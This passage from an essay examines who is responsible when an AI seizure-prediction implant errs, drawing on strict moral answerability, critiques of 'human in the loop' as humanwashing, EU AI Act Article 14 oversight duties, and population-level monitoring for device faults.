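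For ordinary tools, such as an old car or a gun, people usually hold the operator responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for an autonomous system without an operator, and warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have much effect. A seizure light has a user, so diffuse responsibility is the more likely problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues ask who will have to go to court if the device misses a seizure and somebody gets hurt: the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator that approved it.

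Matthias's argument is not very convincing for such a device. If 1,000 patients have an implant like the driver's, the company can expect about four seizures a day after a blue light, although it can't tell which patients will have them. It can warn patients about the error rate, decide how readily the light turns red, and set money aside for people who get hurt. It is responsible for doing these things well even though it can't foresee any particular error.

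Users can be responsible too. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and minimal knowledge of how the systems perform. But if the company and the driver have both done everything they should, perhaps nobody is to blame for the cyclist's injury. This leaves a gap in responsibility only in the sense that a crash caused by an undetectable tyre fault does.

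The cyclist may still deserve an explanation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a kind of responsibility called *strict moral answerability*, which does not depend on fault. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails and appointments an hour. She can't review every action without losing the benefit of the agent, so she sets rules for it in advance, specifies when it must consult her, and revises the rules after seeing what it did. She has to answer for the harm it causes because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

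The driver had such an opportunity when she decided how to use her implant, and the company had one when it set the warning threshold. On this view, both would owe it to the cyclist to explain why they thought the risk was acceptable, even if neither was at fault. This seems fairer than looking for someone to blame, but insurance or liability law still has to cover the cyclist's medical bills.

Institutions can also protect themselves from blame by having a person make the final decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They quote Ben Green's objection that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They add that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based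 solely on automated processing, so including a person with little influence may weaken protection for the people affected.

A manufacturer could similarly say that its implant only predicts and the patient always decides. That would be true, and it would make her responsible for ignoring a red light without a good reason, but not for a wrong blue light, because she had no way to catch the error.

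### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, overseers must be able to do the following, as far as the circumstances require:

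- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Organisations that use such systems must also give their overseers the training, authority and support they need. Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions broadly match causal power, epistemic access and self-control. But they consider the list uneven because it specifies a stop button but is vague about how much overseers must understand. They also note that it requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. That omission would matter for a seizure implant, as in the case of the missed dose.

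These duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even when the duties apply, a person could understand the device's limits, resist automation bias, read the light correctly and feel free to ignore it, yet still be unable to tell whether today's forecast is right. Adding a human doesn't reliably improve decisions either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions.

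An overseer with access to many patients' records could do more. If a hospital follows 1,000 patients who have the same type of implant as the driver and records their seizures reliably, it should see about 28 seizures after blue lights in a week. If the number rose to 56, the overseer would have good reason to suspect a fault and warn everyone, even though she could not have checked any of the forecasts when the patients received them.
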